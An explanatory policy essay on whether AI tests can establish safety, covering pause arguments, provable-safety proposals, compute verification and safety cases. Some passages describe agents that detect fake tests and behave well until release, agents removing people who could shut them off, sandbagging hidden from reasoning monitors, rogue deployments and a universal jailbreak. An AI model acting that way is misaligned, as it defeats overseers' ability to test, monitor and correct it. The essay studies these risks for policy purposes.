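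Developers often assume in their safety policies that a less dangerous "precursor" ability will appear before a dangerous one and give warning. They might expect, for example, that a model will find simple software flaws well before it can take over a network. Barnett and Thiergart reply that both abilities may appear between one test and the next, or that a single improvement may produce them together. Under the March version of SB 1047, a developer would have needed both a forecast and an upper bound to exclude a hazardous capability before training, and Barnett and Thiergart say that tests provide neither. The bill's industry opponents therefore had support on this point from people much more worried about AI than they were.

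The two groups want very different laws. Barnett and Thiergart recommend outside audits by people with the same access as the developer's own staff. They also want red lines set well below the level of real danger, to allow for what tests miss. A developer that crossed one would stop until it could make a principled case that continuing was safe. If a regulator feared a model that could exploit 50 per cent of a class of flaws, for instance, it might set the line at 5 per cent. Such a line would stop many harmless models, and Barnett and Thiergart expect developers to press for a higher one. They conclude that tests should not be the main basis for policy, and that rules should state openly what tests cannot show.

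### The burden of proof

Gabriel Alfour, an adviser to the campaign group ControlAI, goes further and calls the whole project of evaluations harmful. He argues that because leading experts have warned that AI could cause human extinction, companies should have to show that their research will not do so before they continue. Evaluators, he says, instead assume that companies may carry on until somebody shows that a particular model is dangerous, which leaves the public, through charities and government agencies, to prove the danger. Alfour too argues that evaluations cannot establish that a system is safe, and he points out that evaluators admit this.

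Alfour adds that testing makes sense only where the law forbids dangerous models, and that work on tests has drawn people and money away from campaigning for such laws. As far as he knew, no outside evaluation had forced a company to hold back a model. The suspension of Claude Fable 5 comes closest to an exception, but it happened after the release. He also says that evaluators depend on the companies for access and often come from the same circles, and that people take the evaluators' silence about extinction as a sign that it is not urgent.

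Much of this is an argument against voluntary testing. A legal right of access would give evaluators less reason to please the companies, and a ban on releasing models that fail would give their findings the force that Alfour says they lack. Developing tests also makes such a law easier to write, because a legislature can hardly ban models with a dangerous capability if nobody can say how to detect it. Whether work on tests has displaced or helped campaigning for laws depends on how people would otherwise have spent their time, and Alfour offers no comparison.

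Alfour's point about the burden of proof is the strongest, but a testing mandate can place that burden on either side. Anthropic's draft bill puts it on the government and the last stage of Hassabis's plan puts it on the developer, yet both could use the same break-in test. If the result was unclear, as METR's was for GPT-5.6 Sol, the model would stay on sale under Anthropic's bill and off the market under Hassabis's plan. Lawmakers who agree with Alfour about who should bear the burden can therefore write that into a testing mandate.

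Even if developers bear the burden of proof, supporters of a mandate would still have to say how much evidence is enough. Alfour wants companies to show beyond doubt that their work will not kill everyone. No test can show that, so a law that adopted his standard would stop frontier development whatever the tests found.

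## The case for a pause until safety can be verified

Other people argue directly for the halt that Alfour's standard would bring about. Their argument has three premises:

1. Nobody can verify that an advanced AI model is safe.
2. If such a model is unsafe, it could do irreversible damage.
3. Nobody should build something that could do irreversible damage unless someone can verify that it is safe.

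If all three premises are true, developers should stop building advanced models until someone can verify their safety. How plausible the first and third are depends on what "verify" means. If it means "prove", the first premise is true of every frontier model today, but the third is very strict, since nobody has proved a nuclear reactor or a new vaccine safe in that sense. If it means "establish with well-founded confidence", the third premise is easier to accept, but the first becomes a claim about the quality of current evidence and could stop being true. The argument fails if the first premise is true only under one meaning and the third only under the other.

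Supporters of a pause defend the first premise in different ways, so they also differ about what would end the pause.

| Basis of the argument | Why nobody can verify safety | What developers would stop building | What would end the pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossibility results | No method can ever do it | Frontier models | Nothing, unless some systems are exempt |
| The state of the science | Nobody yet knows how | Larger models, or only superintelligent ones | Agreement among scientists, or trusted safety rules |
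| The behaviour of capable agents | An agent may see through a test or escape during it | Capable agents that plan for long-term goals | A way to check that such an agent would not escape control |
| The limits of testing | Tests cannot show that dangers are absent | Systems without a proof of safety | A proof that a computer can check |

### Impossibility results and a pause without an end

In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), Roman Yampolskiy writes that even if someone could build a safe system, no one could prove it safe. He supports this partly with quotations from other researchers. Ben Goertzel very much doubts that anyone could design an AI with human-level abilities and prove in advance that it would stay close to its original goals. Another researcher's intuition is that proving anything non-trivial about extremely complex systems is "most likely impossible". These are expert opinions,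 and the theorems discussed earlier do not show that a proof about one particular system must fail. *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021), Yampolskiy's survey with Brcic, lists the uncontrollability of AI with the qualification "under degenerate conditions", which mathematicians use for extreme special cases.

In a Scientific American opinion article, *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence*, Tamlyn Hunt, a scholar at the University of California, Santa Barbara, uses Yampolskiy's work to argue for a pause. Hunt writes that every safeguard will be only probabilistic because nobody can predict what an advanced AI will do. He expects an AI that can improve itself to become superintelligent almost overnight and exploit any gap in those safeguards, however small. He concludes that research on safer AI does harm, because it lets companies keep building in the belief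 that someone will find a solution in time.

Hunt asks for a global pause on frontier models during a collective debate about safety, but his premises support a permanent ban. If every safeguard has gaps and a superintelligent AI will exploit any gap, no debate can produce a safeguard that he should accept. Anyone who bases the first premise on Rice's theorem has the same problem, because the theorem will still be true after any pause. Such a pause can end only if it exempts some class of systems, such as those designed with a proof in mind, since the theorem allows such proofs.

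The theorem also covers ordinary software. Nobody has proved that a web browser is safe, and a browser runs whatever code a website sends it. The second premise of the pause argument exempts browsers, because people can usually repair the damage a faulty one does, but it does not exempt all older software. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported American missiles that did not exist, and an officer correctly judged it a false alarm. A rule against unproven systems that could do irreversible damage would cover that system too. Some supporters of a pause might welcome this, but it means the theorem does not single out frontier AI. Their case for treating frontier AI differently depends on claims about how powerful it will become and how quickly.

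### Waiting for scientists to agree

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter asking developers to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Developers and outside experts would use the time to write safety protocols, and systems that followed them were to be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Criminal courts use that standard without expecting mathematical proof, and the best-known calls for a pause, including this one, do not rely on a theorem. The major developers continued training.

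The institute's October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence calls for a ban only on developing AI that would far exceed human abilities, to last until scientists broadly agree that this can be done safely and controllably and the public strongly supports it. A campaign website, *AI moratorium is necessary to avoid extinction*, calls on governments to stop large training runs until scientists consider it safe to proceed. It argues that banning only dangerous, general AI would preserve most of today's benefits.

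A pause on these terms could end, but someone has to judge whether scientists agree. The campaign website describes the world's top AI scientists as united in alarm. Michael Cohen, a researcher who shares the alarm, told the Center for AI Policy in 2024 that academic opinion was very divided. If lifting the ban required near-unanimity, a few dissenters could keep it in place indefinitely, while a majority vote could lift it based on a test that later turned out to be poor.

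Scientists would also need evidence to reach agreement, and much of it would have to come from experiments on models. A ban on larger training runs would still let them study existing models. But if the dangerous behaviour appears only in more capable models, they would have to decide whether their findings from weaker ones still applied.

### Agents that nobody can test safely

*Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), a short article in *Science* whose co-authors include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, makes a narrower argument about long-term planning agents. These are algorithms that choose between plans by estimating how well each would serve a given goal over a long period. An example is a capable agent trained by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to choose actions that increase a numerical reward given for good results.

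Cohen summarised the argument in two steps in his interview with the Center for AI Policy. First, a very advanced agent of this kind will probably be good at maximising its reward. Second, to be as sure as possible of its reward, it has to remove anything that might interrupt it, including people who could switch it off. The longer version of the argument has several conditions, including that the agent must form theories about the world at least as well as people do and that it must be possible for the agent to take control. Cohen also says that some long-term planning agents would be harmless and even "magnificent", but that nobody knows how to build those.

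Testers need to find out whether a system would escape human control without giving it the chance to do so, according to *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024) from CHAI, the Berkeley research centre where Cohen worked. An agent given a real opportunity to escape may take it, while an agent that notices the opportunity is fake has good reason to behave well until its release. Cohen warns that fake opportunities could work on each new generation of agents for years, in hundreds of published experiments, and then fail with the first agent that recognised them as fake.

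Cohen and colleagues therefore propose that the law forbid developers to build sufficiently capable agents of this kind, and that governments strictly control the resources needed to build them. In the interview, Cohen said that lawmakers should relax the rule as scientists learn how to make such agents safe. Until then, lawmakers would use proxies, such as a list of dangerous capabilities and an estimate of the computation needed to produce them. He would exempt systems that only imitate people, and he accepts that the ban would cover some harmless systems.

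The Hugging Face break-in, which began inside a test, partly supports this argument. But tests also exposed misconduct by GPT-6 Astra, even though it often suspected that the setting was fake. Tests of current models therefore have some value, and Cohen's claim is about more capable agents. Good test results, however, cannot show when developers have built an agent that can fool the tests.

Lawmakers would also have to decide whether today's models already fall under the ban. In 2024 Cohen called chatbots weak reinforcement learners whose abilities came mainly from imitating human text. Developers now rely much more on reinforcement learning and sell agents that work on a task for hours.

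A ban might still allow some agents, such as one Cohen designed. The agent talks with a person in a sealed room and is designed to maximize only the reward it receives before the door opens. When the person presses the button to leave, the agent's episode ends, so it gains no reward by influencing the world outside. The case for trusting it rests on its objective, so testers don't have to give it a chance to escape. Cohen concedes that such an agent would be inconvenient for many businesses.

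### Systems designed to be proved safe

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) would allow advanced AI if it came with a mathematical proof. An AI would write ordinary software together with a proof that the software meets a specification, and chips would run only programs that have such a proof. People would not have to trust the AI or understand its proof, because checking a proof is far easier than finding one. A 300-line program can check proofs in a system that covers nearly all of mathematics. Tegmark and Omohundro regard tests as necessary but not sufficient, so they would add proof to them.

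Some supporters of a pause argue that only proof can make people certain of safety. By Gödel's completeness theorem, a statement that holds in every case the axioms allow has a proof. A computer has a finite number of states, they reason, so if no proof of safety exists, there must be some way to make the computer unsafe, and a sufficiently capable AI may find it. This reasoning is correct for a computer that someone has fully described. However, the shortest proof may be too long for anyone to write down, for example when a model has 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs. Failing to find a proof therefore does not show that there is a flaw, and an attacker looking for a flaw also faces an enormous search.

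Tegmark and Omohundro compare their rule to drug regulation, where a company must satisfy government experts before it can sell a new medicine. But those experts judge statistical evidence from clinical trials, and no drug company supplies a proof. The comparison therefore supports requiring evidence before release better than it supports requiring certainty.

They expect that the verified systems will generally not be neural networks, whose inner workings look "far too messy" to verify easily. Researchers would instead extract what a network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code. In one version of this plan, the AI translates its own knowledge into code. The two authors acknowledge the worry that this may require an AI about as intelligent as a person, and some researchers think it will be too late by then. For now, a rule requiring a safety proof for every frontier model would ban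 all of them, because none has one.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets a somewhat more flexible standard. Under its definition, a guaranteed safe system has three parts besides the AI itself. A world model describes how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier shows that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right. For a self-driving car, the specification might limit the chance of a collision, and the world model would describe the road, the sensors and the other drivers.

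The verifier may supply a proof or an upper limit on the probability of harm. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers on a scale from 0 to 10. Improvised testing is at level 1, standardised tests are at level 2 and automated searches for failures begin at level 4. Level 9 is a reliable upper limit on the probability of failure, including a proof that it is zero, and at level 10 people can read and check the argument themselves. They want level 8 or above for a strong guarantee. Most tests that current laws require would fall well below level 8.

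### Whether a proof can cover the physical world

A proof about software concerns the code, but people want to know what will happen when it runs. In a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, Goertzel objects that a proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physicists next revise their theories. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that current theories are extremely accurate under ordinary conditions, and that the specification can forbid the system from going beyond those conditions.

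That answers Goertzel's objection, but the main difficulty lies outside physics. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves point out that researchers could not tell from a perfect physical theory whether a molecule is poisonous, because this also depends on facts about human cells. Researchers have to learn those facts by experiment, so a proof that a medical AI is safe would rest partly on the kind of evidence the proof was supposed to improve on.

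People are harder still to model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that any model of human behaviour could be both accurate and understandable. They suggest listing a range of things people might do and proving that the system is safe for each. The choice of range then determines both whether the system passes and what the guarantee covers. Suppose someone asks a chatbot which cleaning products are dangerous to mix. No useful answer will pass if the range includes a user who wants to poison a neighbour, but the guarantee will not cover that user if he is left out.

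The same problem arises with other people's software. If an AI agent orders spare parts from a thousand suppliers, proving that none of its normal orders will crash a supplier's outdated computer would require an accurate description of every computer the orders reach.

Dalrymple and colleagues offer three replies to the objection that the world is too complex to model:

- The world model can include its own uncertainty, so that a poor model gives a weaker guarantee.
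- An AI can be a serious danger only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, which suggests that sufficiently accurate models of the world are possible.
- Every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit.

Their own formula shows what the first reply costs. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, and the AI is provably safe according to the model, then the chance that it stays safe for n steps is at least

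(1 − ε)ⁿ.

With ε at one in a million, the formula gives a lower limit on the chance of staying safe of 99 per cent for 10,000 steps, but only 37 per cent for a million. An agent that takes one step a second reaches a million in less than 12 days. The actual chance could be higher, but the proof doesn't guarantee it. A "guaranteed safe" system would therefore have probabilistic assurance, meaning justified confidence that the risk is below some level.

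The second reply is weaker than it looks. An AI that wants to do harm needs only one plan that works and can correct its mistakes along the way, but guaranteeing safety requires a model that is right about every plan the AI might choose. The third reply is fair and is a good reason to write assumptions down, whether or not one can prove anything from them.

Proofs are most promising where the specification is narrow. Dalrymple and colleagues mention computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, and machines that cannot make the DNA of particular pathogens. These would make it harder for a dangerous AI to do harm, even if nobody could verify the AI itself. But a machine that refuses every listed DNA sequence may still make a dangerous unlisted one. Attackers have also broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical weaknesses in the hardware.

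### What counts as good enough

In Scientific American, Hunt describes raising the demand for near-perfect safety with Jan Leike, who led safety work at OpenAI at the time. Leike replied that nothing in the real world is perfect. He said a solution is either "good enough" or not, and that the bar depends on how the technology develops. Leike answered "You already know the answer to this question" when Hunt asked what would happen if superintelligence arrived before there were any strong solutions.

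In his reply, Leike rejects the demand for proof but does not show that any current model is good enough. Hunt answers that the bar must be far higher when a failure could be irreversible. His view has some historical support. Dalrymple and colleagues cite the finding that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, compared with fewer than 0.4 per cent per decade after engineers understood the theory better. Engineers could learn from those collapses because each destroyed only one bridge.

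How safe each model must be depends partly on how many are released. Suppose developers release ten frontier models a year for 30 years, and society will accept a 1 per cent chance that at least one of the 300 causes an irreversible catastrophe. The risk from each model must then be no more than about 1 in 30,000. In the earlier invented example, 4.5 per cent of the models that passed a test were still dangerous. If "dangerous" meant "will cause such a catastrophe", that rate would be more than 1,000 times too high.

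The calculation supports a pause only if the example's starting figure, one dangerous model in ten, is roughly right for catastrophes. Someone who put it at one in a million would think that every model met the standard before anyone tested it. Testing cannot settle this disagreement, because evaluators can't count irreversible catastrophes in repeated trials. High stakes justify requiring that the probability of catastrophe be very small, which is still a lower standard than proof of safety.

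Hunt's second reason for rejecting probabilities is that a lock that keeps out 99 per cent of burglars may stop none of the best ones, and a superintelligent AI would be better than any burglar. The comparison is sound for an AI that is hostile and vastly more capable than its overseers, but it justifies a halt today only if such an AI could appear almost without warning. Hunt thought such an AI might already be emerging, citing reports about an OpenAI project called Q*. Models have since improved quickly, but through successive releases that evaluators could compare.

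Yampolskiy disagreed with Hunt about imperfect safeguards. He told Hunt that safety research might raise the chance of a controllable AI from 1 per cent to 2 per cent. Hunt put it closer to one in a trillion rising to two in a trillion, and Yampolskiy replied, "So you're telling me there's a chance." Neither estimate is based on measurement. If Yampolskiy's is right, the research is well worth doing, but there would still be a 98 per cent chance that the AI could not be controlled, which is a strong reason not to build it.

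### Slowing down without waiting for proof

AI company employees who wrote to the US government in July 2026 wanted tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Neither appeal makes further development conditional on a proof of safety.

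People can support a slower pace without accepting any version of the unverifiability argument, because it would give evaluators more time to study each model and replace tests that models have outgrown. That would make a testing mandate more useful.

Supporters of a pause can answer that a two-year delay does not by itself prevent an uncontrollable AI. The extra time helps only if people use it to improve safeguards, and calling for a slower pace leaves open what they must achieve before going further. Leading companies also have a commercial reason to favour a slowdown that keeps their competitors behind.

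A developer can pause for a limited purpose. OpenAI's later training pause ended once the company had cut its models off from the internet, a condition that engineers could check. The company did not have to show that its models were safe in every respect.

### Checking that everyone has stopped

A global pause would require verifying compliance, which would be much simpler than verifying a model's safety because inspectors would only have to establish that nobody was training a forbidden model. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* concludes that nobody can yet reliably verify the inner workings of frontier models to an outside party. It judges that inspectors can verify, now or soon, how much computing power a developer uses and whether it goes to training or to serving users.

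The case for monitoring computing power is that frontier training needs huge amounts of it, in large data centres that are hard to hide. One company, TSMC, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips. Under one scheme the Board describes, a developer would notify its government or an international body before a large training run, and the owner of the computers would check the notification before granting access. The Board also lists audits, tamper-resistant software records and legal protection for employees who report violations.

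Koonin's objection that a dangerous training run looks like any other large computing job is still partly valid. The Board describes tamper-detecting meters that would measure chips' power use and communication but could not reveal what the chips were computing. More sophisticated devices inside the chips might. Among experts consulted about using such devices between rival states, the most optimistic thought they could be ready for mass production in two years for tens of millions of dollars, and the most pessimistic thought the task impossible. A developer could also rent computers in a country that had not joined the pause.

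A limit on computing power would need regular revision too. Suppose a treaty banned training runs above 10²⁶ operations, and better methods each year halved the computation needed to reach a given capability. After five years, a run of about 3 × 10²⁴ operations would produce a model as capable as the ones the treaty was meant to prevent. Inspectors would have to look for smaller and smaller projects, and there would be many more of them.

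Tegmark and Omohundro would build the rule into the hardware. Their chips would stop working without a steady supply of digital tokens from a regulator, who could halt an AI system by withholding them. This would make cheating harder, but only after the new chips had replaced the old ones. The Board expects it to take a few years to develop sophisticated on-chip checks and install them in enough of the world's computers.

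No such system would catch everyone. If inspectors had a 90 per cent chance of detecting any one secret training run, and ten developers each tried it independently, the chance that at least one would succeed is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%.

A treaty with imperfect checks could still prevent most violations, because fewer parties would attempt them if they expected to be caught. Arms control treaties have worked on this basis. But a supporter of the pause who accepts a treaty because it makes a disaster less likely has accepted probabilistic evidence where the stakes are as high as in pre-deployment testing. A secret project might build the system that everyone else had agreed not to build, with less outside scrutiny than a company under a testing mandate would face. The pause could therefore fail irreversibly, and nobody could verify in advance that it would not.

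## How regulators and evaluators defend evidence short of proof

Supporters of mandatory testing accept that no test proves a model safe. They argue that officials can base a release decision on weaker evidence, as long as everyone knows what that evidence covers. Testing organisations say much the same about their own work.

### What evaluators claim for their tests

In February 2024, three months after its launch, Britain's AI Safety Institute (since renamed the AI Security Institute) wrote that its goal was "not to designate any system as 'safe'" and that its tests did not assess every aspect of a system's safety (AI Safety Institute, 2024). It did not guarantee that its feedback to developers was accurate, and it took no responsibility for their release decisions. It described itself as a secondary check, not a regulator. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier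 AI systems* adds that the science of evaluation is too young for outside evaluators to certify a model.

The institute instead defends outside testing as a way to check a company's claims, find weaknesses that the developer can repair, and prepare governments for new capabilities. Repeated tests also reveal trends. Between 2021 and 2023, language models' accuracy on 101 of the institute's microbiology questions rose from about 5 to 60 per cent. That rise gave officials a reason to look harder at biological misuse, although none of the scores showed whether a model was safe. Convergence Analysis (2024), a policy research group, argues that without such tests, people would most likely learn of a catastrophic risk from a near miss or the catastrophe itself.

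METR's disclaimer concerns its independence. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report. METR understood that the staff would check only for confidential material, and says it did not change its conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that relied on private information, so METR tells readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. A law giving the evaluator a right to publish could solve this problem, but better tests would not.

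Evaluators usually limit their conclusions. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR was given access to companies' most capable internal models and assessed the danger of a rogue deployment, in which AI agents run without the company's permission. METR concluded that agents of that date could not have hidden a large rogue deployment from a company that was actively investigating, or kept it running against a determined effort to shut it down. In the same passage, quoted in Futurism's *Top AI Models Showing Disturbing Behavior as They Become More Advanced* (2026), METR warned that this risk could increase rapidly. Because the conclusion covers one danger and the agents of two particular months, others can dispute it with evidence. It would be much harder to know what evidence would count against a general statement that the models are safe.

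Even limited conclusions take time. The AI Security Institute described three levels of testing, starting with automated tests that take one to two weeks, including the report. If the results are concerning, testers spend another one to two weeks on tests designed for that model, and after a serious finding, outside experts work for several weeks. A model that needed all three levels could take longer than the 30 days the White House's voluntary review allows. The institute also doesn't know how well the quick tests predict the results of the slow ones, so evaluators who stop early may miss a danger.

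### What the European code and California's law ask for

A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 describes one way for developers to meet the EU AI Act's duties for the most capable models. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the code's safety chapter the clearest account to date of what the EU expects from frontier developers.

A company that signs the code promises to write down its criteria for acceptable risk and to judge its models against them before deciding whether to go on developing, selling or using a model. The code therefore also applies before release, when employees may already be using the model. Because each company chooses its own criteria, two companies could get the same test results and make different decisions.

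The code also tells companies to leave a safety margin for uncertainty, including the chance that testers failed to bring out everything a model can do. In the break-in example, a developer that considered 20 successes in 100 unacceptable might set its limit at 10. The right size for the margin is hard to know. Better tools raised GPT-4 Turbo's success rate on one type of software flaw from 5 to 71 per cent, so even a tenfold margin would have been too small in that case.

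Under the code (European Commission, 2025), certainty is grounds for an exemption. Companies accept that they will often need state-of-the-art methods "unless systemic risk can be conclusively ruled out" by simpler ones. A company without conclusive evidence must therefore do more work, but it may still release its model. The first version of California's SB 1047 treated near-certainty similarly.

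California's SB 53 sets no level of acceptable risk. It requires a large developer to carry out its published plan, which the California Legislature's digest calls a frontier AI framework. The law firm Latham & Watkins says the framework explains how the company identifies, assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. Another firm, Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), says the law also calls for more openness about the thresholds for these risks.

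In the findings that open *SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature states that safety will depend partly on developers taking "due care" in proportion to the foreseeable risks, and that the law is meant to create transparency. A developer that wrote a complete but unambitious framework, followed it and reported honestly could probably comply.

Ziosi defends this limited aim because disclosures give lawmakers evidence for the next law. But this works only if somebody can check the companies' disclosures, and Ziosi thinks California still has to strengthen its ability to do that.

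Many experts would require outside checks before release. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) reports a survey in which 62 to 87 per cent of experts, depending on the kind of risk, agreed that independent audits before deployment would be effective. These figures measure expert opinion rather than the results of mandatory audits of frontier models, which nobody had yet tried.

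### The parts of a safety case

A list of test results does not explain why a model is safe enough to release. A safety case does, by setting out a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In Britain, operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms have to write one. A safety case for an AI model has five parts:

1. The claim says what will not happen, under what conditions and for how long. For example: "For the next six months, public access to this model will not enable an unskilled person to shut down a hospital's network."
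2. The argument divides the claim into smaller claims that together imply it.
3. The evidence supports each smaller claim, for instance with test results or monitoring records.
4. The assumptions are things that the developer relies on without testing them, such as that nobody will steal the model.
5. The doubts are reasons why the argument might be wrong, each with the developer's answer.

An inability case is an argument that the model is not capable of the harm. In the hospital example, a model that could help an unskilled person shut down a hospital's network could also break into a small, undefended copy of a network. This model cannot break into the copy, even when experts help it, so it cannot help an unskilled person shut down the hospital's network.

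The conclusion follows if both premises are true. Each premise depends on several other claims, and any of them may fail.

| Link in the case | Support for it | How it can break |
|---|---|---|
| Experts have listed the ways to attack | Security specialists study past attacks | The model finds a way that nobody listed |
| Anything able to do the real attack could do the test | The copy is small and has no defenders | The real attack doesn't need the skill that the test measures |
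| The model fails the test | It has no success in 300 runs, so its true rate is probably below 1 per cent | The scoring is wrong, or the runs are unlike real attacks |
| Testers drew out the model's full ability | They switch off filters, add tools and train the model further | Attackers find better tools, or the model holds back |
| Nothing important changes after the test | The developer monitors use and tests new versions | The developer adds a tool, or someone steals the model |

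The second link is easy to get wrong. Evaluators call a stand-in for a dangerous task a proxy. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) point out in *Declare and Justify* that success at the proxy must be necessary for success at the dangerous task. It isn't enough for the proxy to look easier, as it usually does. Suppose a model is bad at finding software flaws but good at persuading people. It could fail on the copied network, which has no employees, and still help an attacker talk a hospital receptionist into revealing a password.

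A wider range of tests strengthens the case by making it less dependent on any one test. The AI Security Institute found that a model's performance can vary greatly between areas of hacking, so a low score in one area is not enough to judge how much the model could help in others.

The institute also says it is still far from being able to claim that it draws out close to the most a motivated attacker could get from a model. METR had an AI system review GPT-5's written reasoning to check whether the model was deliberately underperforming. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) says the review helped METR conclude that this was unlikely, and also caught many cases of cheating. The review is useful evidence as long as the written reasoning shows what the model is trying to do. A model that learned to keep plans to underperform out of its written reasoning could pass the same review.

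### Two real inability judgements

METR tested early AI agents for the ability to gain resources, copy themselves and adapt to new problems. According to Convergence Analysis, METR gave 12 tasks to four agents, three built on GPT-4 and one on Claude. All four found a password stored in a file system, but none tricked a university student into giving up login details. One agent researched a different person with the student's name and made an unconvincing copy of Harvard's login page.

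METR concluded that casual users of those versions were highly unlikely to come close to the dangerous level without fine-tuning. This is a good inability judgement because it specifies the versions, users and conditions. METR also warned that agents with better tools or larger models could soon do much better, so its conclusion could not support releasing a later model.

METR's judgement of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max relied on its earlier finding that small further improvements on models like GPT-5 were unlikely to create risks from automated AI research or from AI systems copying themselves beyond human control. METR estimated the new model's time horizon at 162 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. It found no changes to the model's design, training incentives or means of action that mattered for these risks, and called the model a "low-risk incremental improvement".

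This kind of argument requires a reliable measurement and a wide gap between that measurement and the dangerous level. METR could not measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon reliably and did not have as wide a gap, so it had to rely more on other evidence to judge that model.

### When the model is capable of the harm

Once a model passes a test for a dangerous capability, its developer can no longer argue that the model is unable to cause the harm, and has to argue instead that safeguards, restricted access or monitoring will prevent it. OpenAI reached this point in cybersecurity when it concluded that GPT-6 Astra met the company's "critical" threshold.

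GPT-5.5 is an example of how such a case can fail. AISI considered it the world's most capable model on individual cyber tasks, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), and OpenAI released a version to the public with safeguards. AISI had found a universal jailbreak, a method that reliably gets around a model's safeguards, in six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed the fix, but AISI could not properly test the final version. AISI's independent evidence therefore covered a version that customers did not get, and the case for the released version depended on evidence that OpenAI had arranged.

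AISI's result was still informative, because the six hours of expert effort measured how much protection the safeguards gave. In an earlier project, users had got past a model's safeguards immediately with basic prompts. The two tests differ too much to show a trend, but a regulator learns more from the hours of effort required than from a "passed" or "failed". Six hours of work may be enough to stop a casual user, but it is a minor obstacle for a criminal group, and no obstacle to anyone if somebody publishes the method.

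A developer that relies on monitoring also needs to know how often it works. In a demonstration for the AI Safety Institute, Redwood Research had one model write code with deliberate weaknesses and a less capable model look for them. The second model missed about half. The set-up was simple and the models are now old, so the figure does not describe current monitors. A developer would need to measure the success rate of its own monitor, including when the stronger model is trying to get past it.

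### Adding up the doubts

A safety case can look stronger than it is because every link seems likely. Suppose a reviewer thinks each of the five links in the hospital example has a 4 per cent chance of being broken. The chance that at least one is broken could then be as high as 20 per cent. Suppose also that the chance of a disaster is one in a million if every link holds and one in 1,000 if any link is broken. With the 20 per cent figure, the overall chance is

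0.8 × 10⁻⁶ + 0.2 × 10⁻³ ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁴,

or about 1 in 5,000. This is 200 times the figure the developer would get by assuming that its case was correct. Nearly all of the risk comes from the possibility of a mistake in the argument, so running the same test ten times as often would barely reduce it. A review that halved the chance of a broken link would cut the risk almost in half.

These numbers are invented, and reviewers have little data for choosing real ones, but they can still use the structure of the calculation to decide where to look. A broken link removes a reason to think the model is safe but does not show that it is dangerous, and the developer may be able to replace that reason with another.

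### Medicines, airliners and nuclear plants

Regulators already approve medicines, airliners and nuclear plants without proof of safety. They combine evidence collected beforehand with protection against whatever that evidence missed.

| Industry | Evidence before use | Protection against what it misses | Difference for frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicines | Animal tests, then trials in people | Reports of side effects, later trials, withdrawal from sale | Nobody can recall a model that people have downloaded |
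| Airliners | Rules for designing and checking each part, plus tests | Duplicate systems, accident investigations, grounding | Few practices have a long record of success |
| Nuclear plants | Analysis of known ways to fail | Separate backup systems and physical barriers | One attack may defeat several safeguards |

Medicines are the most common comparison. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI*, call the American system approval regulation, because the regulator requires a company to run tests and then uses the results to decide whether the company may continue. A company tests a new molecule on animals, then checks its basic toxicity in healthy people, then studies its safety and benefits in patients. The regulator reviews all the results before it allows sales, and can later order more trials, change the label or withdraw the drug.

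Drug trials miss rare side effects. A trial of 3,000 patients has about a 22 per cent chance of including nobody with a side effect that affects one person in 2,000. Regulators accept this because they will probably hear about later cases and can stop sales.

Carpenter and Ezell explain that drug approval is workable because the regulator knows which molecule it is approving and who makes it, and can see that the company is running tests. Companies find it hard to sell an unapproved drug in secret because doctors and insurers would have to take part. Regulators also know where to look for most of the harm. For example, many drugs strain the liver, and researchers have well-established ways to measure that risk.

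They doubt that a simple copy of this system would suit frontier AI. The product is hard to define. For example, if a customer connects an approved model to a company's payment system as an agent, the model's weights are unchanged, but it can now do damage that it could not do in the test. The harms may also be too uncertain for anyone to assign them probabilities, the risks may spread from one user to others, and several companies may take part in building and running a single system.

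Other features of approval regulation could suit AI companies quite well. According to Carpenter and Ezell, drug companies earn more from new products than from old ones, so they have a strong reason to keep the regulator's trust. Frontier developers also depend on new models, but they would have the same incentive only if a regulator could delay their next model, and a disclosure law does not give it that power. Carpenter and Ezell also suggest that approval may work better in industries with few firms, and few firms can afford to train a frontier model.

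Developers have borrowed the idea of staged use, as with Claude Mythos Preview and Astra's advanced cyber features. Early users can find faults before millions of people encounter them. But trusted partners behave differently from attackers, so developers learn little about misuse from them. The first stage also doesn't protect against a model that could do irreversible damage inside its developer's own systems.

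METR points out that a company can withdraw a model from sale or stop using it internally, but once the company has trained the model, someone may steal it. METR therefore recommends requiring strong security for powerful AI long before deployment, as regulators of pathogens and nuclear technology do.

Aviation authorities approve software largely by checking that engineers followed good practice. Decades of flight records and accident investigations show them which practices work. In 2024, the AI Safety Institute found "virtually no established standards of best practice" for testing advanced AI. An official could check whether a developer had followed a standard procedure, but would have had much weaker grounds than an aviation authority for believing that the procedure prevents accidents.

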